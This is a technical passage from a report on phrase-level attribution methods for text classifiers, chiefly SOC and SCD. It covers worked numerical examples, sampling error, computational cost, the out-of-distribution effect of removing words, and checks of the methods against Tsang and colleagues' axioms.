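$$\phi(p, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in \mathcal{S}} [\,s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta, p\}};\, \hat{x}_\delta;\, 0_p)\,].$$

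Each term in the sum is an ordinary occlusion score in a sentence that the language model has partly rewritten.

Suppose we score "interesting" in the earlier two-word input "not interesting" with $N = 1$, and the language model draws "very", "quite", "not" and "an" as left neighbours. The scores for "not" come from the earlier example, and the others are newly invented.

| Sampled neighbour | Class score with "interesting" | Class score with padding | Difference |
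|---|---|---|---|
| very | +2.8 | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| quite | +2.3 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| not | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| an | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |

The average is 5.8 / 4 = +1.45, while plain occlusion gave −1.2. SOC scores "interesting" as a positive word even though it follows "not" in the input. If the input had been "very interesting", the language model would have drawn from the same distribution, because the calculation does not use the original neighbour.

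The word "not" is scored in the same way, from sampled right neighbours. Suppose they are "interesting", "bad", "only" and "a". In earlier examples, the effect of "not" was −3.6 before "interesting", +2.5 before "bad" and −0.2 before "only". If its effect before "a" is −0.4, the average is about −0.43. The whole phrase has no neighbours to replace, so its score is the difference between the full input and a row of padding, which is −1.6. Subtracting both words' scores gives a surplus of −1.6 − 1.45 + 0.43, or about −2.6. The true value was −3.2 and occlusion gave +3.2, so SOC gets the sign right and recovers most of the size. It falls short because some of the sampled neighbours also interact with the word being scored.

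How much it loses depends on the language model. In this example, the other three neighbours have an average difference of +2.33, so "interesting" would get a negative score only if "not" made up about two thirds of the sample. That is unlikely for most words, but more likely for a word like "fails" or "worth" that people often use with a negation. The SOC score of such a word largely measures its effect when negated.

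A score from a limited number of samples also varies by chance. If the four neighbours were equally likely and SOC drew $K = 20$ samples from them, the standard error of the score would be about 0.35, so scoring the same word in the same sentence twice would often give results several tenths apart. A surplus combines three scores, so if their errors were similar and independent, its standard error would be about 0.6. That is as large as the +0.6 surplus between "very" and "good" in this report's first example tree, though small compared with the −3.0 for the negation. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

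INK Lab's instructions include a line of sample output for a film review, in which "best" scores +0.83, "film" +0.10 and "best film" +0.81. The phrase's surplus is about −0.12. Adding "the", which scores +0.18, gives "the best film" a score of +1.00 and a surplus of +0.02. Surpluses this small could easily be due to chance, and a user would have to repeat the calculation with new samples before drawing conclusions from them.

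### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

SCD uses the same sampled contexts inside the network. It keeps CD's division of every hidden value into a phrase part $\beta$ and a remainder, but changes the rule for activation functions to

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_\gamma[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)] = \mathbb{E}_h[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)].$$

Here $h$ is the complete input to the activation function in a sentence with sampled neighbours. Subtracting $\beta$ from $h$ removes the phrase's contribution, so the rule measures the average change the phrase makes to the unit's output. CD averages just two cases, one with the actual context and one with no context. SCD instead averages over sampled contexts.

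SCD first runs the classifier normally on the $K$ sampled sentences and records the input to every activation function. It then decomposes the original sentence from the first word to the last, as CD does. At each activation function, it subtracts the current $\beta$ from each of the $K$ recorded inputs and averages the resulting changes in the function's output. SOC masks the phrase once, at the input, and then runs the network normally, whereas SCD subtracts an estimate of the phrase's contribution at every operation, so an error in one estimate carries over into the next.

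The tanh unit from the previous section shows the effect of the new rule. The phrase adds 1 to the unit's input, and the other words add 0, 2 or −2. Suppose the sampled contexts add these same three values, each with equal weight.

| Input from the actual context, $\gamma$ | Change if the phrase is removed | CD score | SCD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.332 |
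| −2 | 0.202 | 0.482 | 0.332 |

SCD's score is the average of the second column, (0.762 + 0.031 + 0.202) / 3 = 0.332, regardless of the actual sentence's context. The remainder is the unit's output minus this score. For $\gamma = 2$, the output is 0.995 and the remainder is 0.663. For $\gamma = -2$, the output is −0.762 and the remainder is −1.093.

A score of 0.332 is less than half of the phrase's effect by itself, because in two of the three contexts the other words have already pushed the unit close to its limit, where the phrase can change little. SCD therefore measures a phrase's average effect over the sampled contexts, whereas ACD's rule measures its effect with nothing else present.

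INK Lab's code relaxes the rule slightly by adding the actual sentence to the sampled ones. With $K = 20$, the actual sentence has a weight of 1/21. If the twenty samples average 0.332, the phrase scores 0.352, 0.317 or 0.326, depending on the actual context. At a single activation function, this version is 1/21 as sensitive to the actual context as occlusion, while CD is half as sensitive as occlusion.

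### Products, gates and normalisers

An LSTM also multiplies values together, and CD moves any product that involves a word outside the phrase to the remainder. SCD treats products like activation functions. For two factors with complete values $h_a$ and $h_b$ in a sampled sentence, the calculation in the code amounts to

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h_a \odot h_b - (h_a - \beta_a) \odot (h_b - \beta_b)\,],$$

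the average fall in the product when the phrase's part disappears from both factors. (The code also includes the actual sentence in this average, with its weight of 1/21.)

This solves a problem with how CD handles memory. In the earlier example, three later words each set the forget gate to 0.9, so the network kept 73% of the phrase's content, but CD assigned the phrase only 12.5%. At each later word, SCD multiplies the phrase's part by the gate's average value over the sampled contexts. If that average is also 0.9, the phrase keeps 73% of its content, as in the network. Jumelet and colleagues had made a similar change to the rule for products when they traced how an LSTM retains information about a plural subject, but they used the gate values from the actual sentence.

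Context also affects CD's scores through the undivided output gate. In the earlier example, the gate turned a part of 0.762 into 0.69 in one sentence and 0.23 in another. SCD averages over sampled contexts here too. If the phrase itself does not influence the gate and the sampled gates average 0.6, the phrase gets 0.46 in both sentences.

The code appears to contain another error here. It records the input to the logistic function for the other gates, but for the output gate it records the function's output and then applies the function again. If the phrase contributes 1 of the output gate's total input of 4, the true change in the gate is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, but the code would compute 0.23. This overstates a phrase's influence on gates that are almost fully open. The error affects only LSTMs, since BERT has no such gates, and it is hard to know how much it changed the published scores.

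BERT raises a different difficulty. Its layer normalisation divides the vector at each position by the spread of its numbers, and softmax divides each exponential by a sum of exponentials. The phrase and the context both affect these divisors, or normalisers, and there is no natural way to separate their effects. Jin and colleagues got better results when they did not decompose the normaliser for phrases shorter than some threshold, on the assumption that a short phrase has a negligible effect on it.

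The assumption is doubtful at the phrase's own position in the first layer, where the vector comes almost entirely from the phrase. It is more plausible in later layers, but a normaliser that is not split between phrase and context can make the phrase's part depend on the context again. If that part is 1 and the vector has a spread of 2 in one sentence and 4 in another, dividing by the spread gives 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. So when the normaliser comes from the actual sentence, SCD on BERT depends on context even with a perfect sample of contexts. SOC does not have this problem because it does not decompose anything.

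### Cost and access

SOC runs the classifier twice for each sampled context, or 40 times per phrase with $K = 20$. In a tree with two branches at each join, a 19-word sentence has 37 nodes, 19 for the words and 18 for the joins. Scoring the whole tree takes about 37 × 40 = 1,480 runs, compared with 38 for plain occlusion. If all 2,210 test sentences of SST-2 were that length, scoring them would take about 3.3 million runs, plus the work of the language model. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. Speed matters more when SOC is part of training, as it was when Kennedy and colleagues penalised the scores of group names.

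For each phrase, SCD needs $K$ ordinary runs and one decomposed run, which makes 21 runs per phrase and 777 for the same tree. The comparison somewhat understates the computation SCD needs, because the decomposed run has to go through all the recorded values at every activation function and every product.

The larger practical difference is that SOC needs only class scores, while SCD needs the trained weights, the value of every hidden unit and a rule for every type of operation. SOC therefore works without changes on an LSTM, on BERT or on a commercial classifier that returns scores over the internet. For SCD, INK Lab has one program for LSTMs, which recomputes the network equation by equation, and a separate one for BERT. Every new kind of layer requires another rule, with choices like the one about normalisers, and a mistake in a rule is hard to notice because the parts still add up to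 the right total. But SCD also gives the phrase's part of every hidden value, which SOC cannot do. This could help a researcher find where in the network two phrases interact.

### How much context dependence remains

Words outside a finite window stay in every sampled sentence. In "nobody I know found the film interesting" with $N = 1$, the window around "interesting" covers only "film", so every sample contains "nobody" and the score of "interesting" includes the effect of the negation, as an occlusion score would. With $N = 10$, the window covers the whole sentence and the problem disappears.

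In longer texts, some dependence on the original context remains. For a 19-word sentence and $N = 10$, the window around the tenth word covers all the other words, but the window around the first word leaves the last eight unchanged. On average, about four of the other 18 words stay unchanged. In a 40-word Yelp review, at least 19 stay unchanged for any single word. Jin and colleagues expect distant words to matter less because words usually interact with their neighbours, and their tests of different window sizes support this. But the expectation is about averages, and there are exceptions. In "I would not, whatever my friends and their children may tell you, call this interesting", a small window around "interesting" leaves the distant "not" unchanged, even though it negates the word.

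Distant words can also reduce a phrase's score even when they have no grammatical connection to it. If a review calls the film "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable" outside the window, the class score may already be close to its maximum, so removing "interesting" changes little in any of the sampled versions. Jin and colleagues suggest that for longer texts, Shapley values could replace the occlusion step inside SOC, with the phrase and the other words treated as players. This would include cases where some of the distant praise is absent and the phrase still has an effect, but it would require many more model runs.

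Context can also affect the score less visibly, through the language model. The samples depend on the distant words, so they can differ between two sentences that contain the same phrase. In a hostile review, the model might draw "not" before "interesting" in half of the samples instead of a quarter. With the invented numbers, this would lower the word's score from +1.45 to +0.57, although the classifier and the word are the same. The samples also depend on the phrase itself, but this doesn't make the score vary with context, because the phrase is the same in each sentence. The definition of $\phi^g$ includes this dependence too, since it averages only over sentences in which the phrase occurs.

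Some context dependence may be acceptable, because the argument from the surplus requires only that the two phrases at a join have scores independent of each other. An option in INK Lab's code comes close to this minimum. It uses the parse tree to choose the window instead of counting $N$ words. The tree function provided finds the phrase's parent, so the words replaced are those of the phrase's sibling. When a tree joins "very" and "interesting", the score of "interesting" would average over replacements for "very" while an earlier "not" stayed in place. The instructions recommend the ordinary window with $N = 10$ and $K = 20$, which suits the stronger property that Jin and colleagues wanted.

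Their results allow an indirect check of how far SOC and SCD have that property. Jin and colleagues computed phrase ρ on SST-2 before and after averaging each phrase's scores over all its occurrences, as they did for words. If a method were perfectly context independent, averaging would change nothing, because a phrase has the same human label in every sentence and, in the published evaluation code, its average keeps the same weight as the occurrences it replaces. The phrase scores are a cleaner check than the word scores, because the code counts each distinct word only once after averaging, which gives common words less weight.

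| Method | Change in phrase ρ after averaging, BERT | Change in phrase ρ after averaging, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Input occlusion | +0.028 | +0.007 |
| CD | +0.069 | +0.005 |
| GradSHAP | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| SCD | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| SOC | +0.008 | +0.003 |

SCD and SOC change least on the LSTM and much less than occlusion and CD on BERT, as expected if most of the context dependence were gone. Part of their remaining change must be chance variation from sampling, which averaging also reduces. But GradSHAP changes about as little as SOC on BERT, although nothing in its design makes it context independent. The check is not very sensitive, probably because most phrases of more than a few words occur only once in the test sentences. A better test would measure how much each method's scores for the same phrase vary across dozens of sentences.

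## What replaces the words that are removed

SOC surrounds a phrase with plausible words but still replaces the phrase with padding. The designer of a phrase score must choose how to represent the sentence without the phrase and, if the score should be context-independent, how to represent the phrase without its context. The table shows the four basic operations for the word "interesting" in "the film is interesting".

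| Operation | Example input | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the phrase | the film is [pad] | input occlusion, SOC |
| Resample the phrase | the film is long | input marginalisation |
| Pad or delete the context | [pad] [pad] [pad] interesting | Direct Feed |
| Resample the context | this looks very interesting | SOC, SCD |

SCD needs no stand-in for the phrase, because it subtracts the phrase's contribution inside the network.

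Direct Feed gives the model only the phrase and uses the class score $s(p)$ as the phrase score. For BERT, Jin and colleagues left the sentence in place but switched off attention to every word except the phrase and the [CLS] token. Direct Feed never subtracts the score of an empty input, so if that score is +0.5 for "positive", every phrase score includes the +0.5. It is added once and subtracted twice in the surplus, which makes the surplus 0.5 too low.

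### Sentences with holes

Padding normally fills the space after a short text ends, so it rarely if ever appears mid-sentence in a classifier's training data. The out-of-distribution objection is that replacing a word with padding makes the sentence unlike that data, so a change in the output may be caused by the padding and have little to do with the missing word.

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but removing almost any word would change the classification to negative. Many words in a positive review would then appear important, and many in a negative review would appear to have no effect, whatever their meaning.

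Holes can also distort the surplus. Suppose any hole lowers the "positive" score by 1.0, however long it is, and the words "of" and "the" have no effect of their own. Occlusion gives "of" +1.0, "the" +1.0 and "of the" +1.0, so the surplus is −1.0 and the tree shows an interaction between two words that have no effect. If the score fell by 1.0 for each missing word, the phrase would get +2.0 and the surplus would correctly be zero. SOC has the same problem, since it also pads the phrase.

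Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Their classifier assigned "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on the sentence's sentiment. They attribute such drops to neural networks' tendency to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

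Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that explanations based on inputs with missing words partly reflect the model's prior and the random seed, which sets its starting values. Users expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data. Hase, Xie and Bansal propose Counterfactual Training, which includes inputs with missing words in the classifier's training so that they are no longer unlike its training data. They do not guarantee that this removes the influence of the seed and the prior. The method also requires a new training run, so it cannot be used to explain a classifier that is already in use.

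### Direct Feed and the inverted labels

Direct Feed is a good test of how much the two properties of Jin and colleagues achieve by themselves. Its score depends only on the phrase, so it is context independent by definition. In the BERT version, the phrase keeps its place in the sentence, so its position may still affect the score. The score is also non-additive, because the network's response to "not interesting" can differ from any sum of its responses to "not" and "interesting". Direct Feed needs only one run of the model per phrase.

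On LSTMs it works surprisingly well. Jin and colleagues report these correlations:

| Method and model | Word ρ, SST-2 | Phrase ρ, SST-2 | Word ρ, Yelp | Word ρ, TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Feed, LSTM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SOC, LSTM | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Direct Feed, BERT | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| SOC, BERT | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With an LSTM, Direct Feed matches SOC on the SST-2 phrases and slightly beats it on Yelp, but with BERT it is far behind in every comparison. One possible reason is that an LSTM processes a single word just as it processes the first word of any sentence, while BERT almost never computes attention over so few positions.

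Jin and colleagues then built a model on which Direct Feed would fail. They trained an LSTM on the usual SST-2 reviews and on isolated words with inverted labels, so it learned to classify "wonderful" as negative when the word appeared alone. The model was as accurate on reviews as the original LSTM. Direct Feed's word ρ fell to −0.38 and its phrase ρ to 0.09, while SOC and SCD still had a word ρ above 0.60 and a phrase ρ above 0.55.

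Direct Feed correctly measured what this LSTM does with isolated words, but users want explanations of predictions on complete reviews, and the network's behaviour on isolated words did not help explain those. Direct Feed still had both properties, non-additivity and context independence, exactly, so having them is not enough to make a method good. A list that assigned a random number to every English phrase would have them too, since each phrase's score would be the same in every sentence and would almost never equal the sum of its parts' scores. A good score also has to depend on what the model does with the kind of text it was built for.

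The test was designed against Direct Feed, but a similar trick should work against SOC. Someone could train a classifier on ordinary reviews and on reviews with padding in the middle and inverted labels. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews might not change, but in a positive review even "the" would get a large positive SOC score, because replacing any word with padding would turn the prediction negative. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) cites earlier research on this kind of manipulation, in which a model is designed to keep methods that remove parts of the input from detecting its use of attributes such as race or gender.

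### Padded and sampled contexts

Padding the context is simpler than sampling it, because it requires no language model and the score has no random variation. To compare the two, Jin and colleagues also ran SOC and SCD on SST-2 with padding instead of sampled words in the window around the phrase. For a given window size, sampling did much better than padding. They show the comparison only as curves, for both the LSTM and BERT.

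The sampled contexts were probably clumsy, which makes it more striking that they apparently worked better than padding as context for a phrase.

The same reasoning should apply to the phrase. Higher nodes in a tree cover more of the sentence, so SOC has to pad more of it to score them, and at the root it pads the whole sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for long phrases and suggest a second round of sampling, which would replace the phrase with other words that fit its surroundings. They found no evidence that this improved performance, but they give no figures, and a weak language model would make any benefit hard to see.

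### Resampling the phrase

Two groups independently proposed resampling the phrase in 2020. Both leave the original context in place and average over possible replacements. With $f$ for the probability of the class, the score is

$$\phi(p, x) = f(x) - \sum_{\hat{p}} P(\hat{p} \mid x_{-p})\, f(x_{-p};\, \hat{p}).$$

Here $x_{-p}$ is the sentence without the phrase, and $P(\hat{p} \mid x_{-p})$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the replacement $\hat{p}$. Both groups used BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining.

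When a removed word is replaced with words that usually appear in its place, its score measures how it compares with them, because the probability-weighted average of the scores of all possible replacements is exactly zero. For example, if the usual words after "the film is" give an average probability of 0.8 for "positive" and "decent" gives 0.7, the score of "decent" is −0.1, even though the classifier treats it as praise.

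Harbecke and Alt used this formula directly, with 100 samples per word. They explained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and compared the word scores with those from deleting the word or replacing it with an "unknown" token. The correlations with deletion were 0.60 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For the "unknown" token they were 0.58, 0.47 and 0.21. The low correlations on CoLA are to be expected, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical and so changes the correct answer.

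One of Harbecke and Alt's examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Only resampling gave "forced" a high score. Replacing it with "warm" or "beautiful" made the classifier label the review positive despite the word "condescending", a weakness that deletion did not reveal. But the correlations show only that the methods differ, not which is better. Harbecke and Alt do not consider their experiments exhaustive and note that no general test of explanation methods exists.

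Kim and colleagues called their version input marginalisation. They converted both probabilities to log-odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$, before subtracting. Replacing the comma in "great fun" with padding gives it a score of about 2.5. BERT assigns a probability of 0.978 to the comma, 0.009 to "a" and 0.002 to "not". Averaging over these three candidates gives a score of about 0.07, which is far more sensible for a comma. To save time, they ignored candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 of BERT's 30,522 tokens and hardly changed the scores.

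One test of input marginalisation replaced the highest-scoring words in a sentence one at a time with words from BERT, until a fifth of the sentence had changed, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A smaller area means that the probability fell faster. On 700 SST-2 sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the "unknown" token and 0.528 for padding. Words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with padding.

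Kim and colleagues criticise SOC for replacing the phrase with a meaningless token, even though it averages over the context. The criticism is fair, but their method doesn't address context dependence, so "interesting" can still get a negative score after "not".

### Words that come back

The comma gets a low score because BERT nearly always puts it back. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that BERT's first choice for a masked word was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on a dataset of sentence pairs and 65% on longer reading-comprehension texts. In those cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of more than 0.8. Restoring the original word leaves the classifier's output unchanged, so a predictable word gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it. For example, BERT restores "hot" in "hot air balloons" with a probability of 0.9997.

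The effect is weaker for less predictable words than Pham and colleagues suggest. They argue that a word restored with a probability of 0.81 cannot score more than 0.19. That is true for differences in probability, but input marginalisation uses differences in log-odds, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a score of 4.6. For "hot", the score is close to zero on either scale.

BERT's replacements can lower word scores and, worse for a tree of phrases, make words seem to interact when the classifier simply adds them. Take "stepping stone", another of the paper's examples, and suppose that each word adds 1.0 to the class score with no interaction, while typical substitutes add nothing. If BERT restores either word with a probability of 0.98 when it can see the other, each word gets a score of 0.02. With both words masked, BERT might restore the pair only one time in ten, which gives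 the phrase a score of 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The phrase then scores 1.76 more than its two words combined, and this surplus comes entirely from BERT's ability to predict each word from the other. Padding would give 1.0 for each word and 2.0 for the phrase, with the correct surplus of zero.

Pham and colleagues also question the evidence for input marginalisation. The test that Kim and colleagues used replaces words with the help of BERT, as the method itself does. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, the ranking on SST-2 reversed (smaller areas are better):

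| Scoring method | Area, words replaced by BERT | Area, words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalisation | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Deleting the word | 0.507 | 0.424 |

Deletion and input marginalisation each do better on the test that removes words in the same way, so neither test can show which method is better. Another test, called ROAR, removes the highest-scoring words from all the texts and trains the classifier again. A larger fall in accuracy means that the method found more useful words. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 74.6% for deletion scores and 76.2% for input marginalisation. This was the only significant difference in six comparisons, so it is weak evidence for deletion. Deletion scores also agreed somewhat better with words that people had highlighted, although input marginalisation had higher precision on SST.

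One reason for the lack of improvement may be that deleting a single word does little harm. It lowered accuracy on SST by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for replacing the word. LIME deletes far more, randomly removing about half of the words to make each of many altered copies of a text, then fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on them. Deleting that many words lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. Pham and colleagues replaced the words LIME removes with BERT's top predictions and got slightly but consistently better results on ROAR, though no better agreement with human highlights.

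They suggest that resampling may be more useful for phrases than for words. This is plausible for the upper nodes of a tree, where the phrase makes up at least half of the sentence, leaving the language model too little context to reconstruct it.

### In-distribution removal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to remove words. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the strictest position. Its definition of feature attribution allows no out-of-distribution inputs, so neither occlusion nor SOC would qualify.

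Other methods use large language models to write the replacements. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) introduces ConceptX, one version of which uses GPT-4o mini to generate neutral words that fit the sentence. Because a neutral word cannot restore the meaning of "wonderful", this version avoids the problem that Pham and colleagues found. However, the explanation then depends on which words the language model generates as neutral.

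Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, adapt LIME in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps in 20 copies of each text and leaves the other words unchanged. The replacements are meant to preserve the predicted label in half of the copies and to change it in the other half, with instructions not to use synonyms for important words. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a word that people had marked as important above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. On SST-2, LIME scored 0.510, Integrated Gradients 0.665 and LIME-LLM 0.681. On a related measure that gives more weight to precision, Integrated Gradients scored 0.483 and LIME-LLM 0.425.

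These results are hard to interpret as evidence about the classifier. The test used only 50 texts from each of three datasets, all of them correctly classified. The method also tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Some of its agreement with people may therefore come from Claude's knowledge of sentiment rather than from what the classifier learned.

Sridhar and colleagues keep the holes and correct the outputs. They define missingness bias as the difference between the classes a model predicts on complete inputs and on inputs with parts removed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a classifier calls 50% of complete reviews negative but 80% of damaged ones, the bias is about 0.19. Their method, MCal, passes the class scores $z$ through a linear correction,

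$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a damaged input matches the original prediction on the complete one. It needs only the model's outputs. They report that it reduces the bias and often competes with retraining on medical images, text and tables.

In the "of the" example, adding 1.0 to the score of every sentence with a gap would remove the false interaction. But MCal applies the same correction to all inputs with a similar share of missing words, so it cannot fix errors that depend on where the gap is or which words surround it. The measure of bias can also miss errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of reviews flip from positive to negative and from negative to positive.

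A more basic solution is to build models for which a missing word is a normal input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict masked words at every position. Its mask token comes to represent "no information at this position", unlike padding in models trained to predict the next word. If the training data included heavily masked sentences, a phrase surrounded by mask tokens would resemble that data, and Direct Feed might work where it failed on BERT. Fine-tuning on complete sentences could undo this advantage. Similarly, Kim and colleagues did not test BERT's mask token as a replacement because it never appeared in their classifiers' own training.

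## Completeness and other axioms proposed for phrase scores

Jin and colleagues chose non-additivity and context independence so that the surpluses in a tree would measure interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed a rival set of axioms in work on single-word scores. The best known, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. In 2020, Tsang and colleagues extended these axioms to groups of words and argued that CD, SCD and SOC violate them. If this is right, the methods in this report lack guarantees that some much simpler word scores have.

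### Six axioms for groups of words

An axiom here is a rule that a method's scores must obey for every model. The rules compare a text $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a neutral text of the same length. For sentiment models, Tsang and colleagues used a baseline of one underscore per token.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. | If a review scores 3.5 and the baseline 0.5, the scores add up to 3.0. |
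| Set Attribution | If the model is a sum of functions of separate groups, each group's score is the value of its function. | For $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the pair gets $x_1x_2$ and the third input gets $x_3$. |
| Sensitivity | A group that accounts for the only difference between text and baseline gets a non-zero score if the output changes. A group that the model ignores gets zero. | If a classifier ignores "the", the word scores zero. |
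| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | Applying ReLU twice instead of once changes no score. |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two models gets the same weighted sum of their scores. | If "dull" scores −1 in one model and −3 in another, it scores −2 in their average. |
| Symmetry | Groups with the same content that the model treats interchangeably get equal scores. | If a classifier ignores word order, two occurrences of "good" score the same. |

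Tsang and colleagues added the Set Attribution axiom. It applies only if each function can reach zero, because otherwise one could move a constant from one function to another without changing the model.

The table does not specify whether completeness requires the scores of single words, of phrases or of some other division of the sentence to add up. Much of the disagreement depends on this choice.

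### ArchAttribute and ArchDetect

Tsang and colleagues designed a score called ArchAttribute to satisfy all six axioms. For a group of words $I$,

$$\phi(I) = s(x_I;\, x'_{\setminus I}) - s(x').$$

The first term is the class score when the words in $I$ stay in place and baseline tokens replace all the others. In "the film is not interesting", the score of "interesting" is the class score of four underscores followed by "interesting", minus the class score of five underscores. This is close to Direct Feed with the score of the empty input subtracted.

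With a fixed baseline, ArchAttribute has both properties that Jin and colleagues wanted. Its formula uses no other words from the sentence, so the context affects the score only through the phrase's position and the sentence's length. The score is also non-additive. In the invented example, it gives "not" −0.4, "interesting" +2.0 and "not interesting" −1.6. The phrase's score minus the sum of its words' scores is therefore −3.2, which is the true surplus.

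Tsang and colleagues use the phrase "not very bad" to defend the underscore as a neutral baseline. Small changes to the vector for "not" strongly affect the prediction because the word interacts with "very bad". As the vector moves towards that of the underscore, small changes stop mattering, which suggests that the underscore does not interact with the phrase. In their tests, ArchAttribute also agreed slightly better with human labels than SOC did. But it has the weakness that Jin and colleagues exposed in Direct Feed. If a classifier were trained to invert its answers for words surrounded by underscores, ArchAttribute would produce inverted scores, even if the classifier handled real reviews well.

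ArchAttribute can score any group of words, including words that aren't adjacent, and ArchDetect chooses which groups to score. ArchDetect measures the squared interaction of every pair of words, both in the original sentence and in the baseline. It then keeps the strongest pairs and merges those that share a word. If "not" interacts strongly with "very", and "very" with "interesting", the three words form one group. Each word that isn't in any of the strongest pairs forms its own group. For a sentence of $p$ words, this takes $p^2 + p + 2$ runs of the model, or 382 for 19 words.

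The method checks only two of the many possible contexts for each pair, so it assumes that no interaction among more than three words depends on a mixture of real words and underscores. This seems reasonable because underscores have no meaning. In a test on four artificial functions of 40 inputs, ArchDetect ranked the true interacting pairs perfectly, while most competing methods were close to chance on three of the functions. The researchers had built the functions around the contexts that ArchDetect examines, so the result confirms that the method works as designed but provides little evidence about how well it works on text.

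### Checking SOC against the axioms

The following year, the survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) listed CD and SCD as failing all six axioms, SOC as satisfying only implementation invariance, and Archipelago, which combines ArchDetect and ArchAttribute, as satisfying all six. The survey gives no proofs. The 2020 paper gives counterexamples only for Set Attribution, and its only objection to SOC in that discussion is that SOC scores runs of consecutive words rather than arbitrary groups.

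Each SOC score is the difference between the class score with the phrase and the class score without it, averaged over sampled contexts. The contexts come from a language model that Jin and colleagues trained without using the classifier.

SOC scores are linear because, if $s = c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2$, every difference splits into the same weighted sum, and so does the average. With a limited number of samples, linearity is exact if both models use the same contexts, and otherwise it holds on average. SOC could be said to fail only because the definition in the 2020 paper requires linearity for every merged group, and SOC has no score for a group with a gap, such as "not" and "interesting" in "not at all interesting". The formula would work for any group, but the language model only fills in the text on either side of a phrase.

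Set Attribution gives a similar result. Suppose that $s(x) = g_1(x_1, x_2) + g_2(x_3)$ and the phrase is the first two words. The sampled third word adds the same $g_2$ to both terms, so it cancels:

$$\phi(p, x) = g_1(x_1, x_2) - g_1(\text{padding}).$$

If $g_1$ is zero for padding, SOC returns exactly what the axiom demands. ArchAttribute needs the same condition on its baseline.

The counterexample of Tsang and colleagues is

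$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 1.$$

The interacting inputs are the first and third, so SOC cannot score them as a phrase. The example also mistakenly uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 1$ as one of the separate functions. This function never falls below 1, so the axiom does not apply. ArchAttribute would not return this function either, because subtracting the baseline removes the constant. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $x_2$ repairs the example. CD with ACD's bias rule still fails the repaired version, because the pair's share of the last bias depends on $x_2$.

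SOC satisfies the half of sensitivity that requires a score of zero for a phrase that never affects the classifier's output, because both terms are then always equal. It can fail the other half, which requires a nonzero score for a word that changes the output on its own. Suppose a text contains one word surrounded by padding, and that word raises the class score. If SOC replaces the padding with sampled words, as it does with ordinary neighbours, the word's positive and negative effects in different contexts may cancel out and give a score of zero. This could nearly happen with a word like "unpredictable", which is praise for a plot and criticism of a car's steering.

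SOC scores can also violate symmetry. For example, a classifier might ignore word order and add 2.0 for each "good", or subtract 1.2 for each "good" if "not" appears anywhere in the text. It treats the two occurrences of "good" in "good film, good cast" alike. But if the language model puts "not" into 10% of the contexts for the first "good" and 25% of those for the second, their SOC scores are +1.68 and +1.20. ArchAttribute gives both +2.0.

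| Axiom | SOC in the survey | SOC according to its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | fails | fails, except for the score of the whole sentence |
| Set Attribution | fails | holds for runs of consecutive words |
| Sensitivity | fails | one half holds, the other can fail |
| Implementation invariance | holds | holds |
| Linearity | fails | holds for runs of consecutive words |
| Symmetry | fails | can fail |

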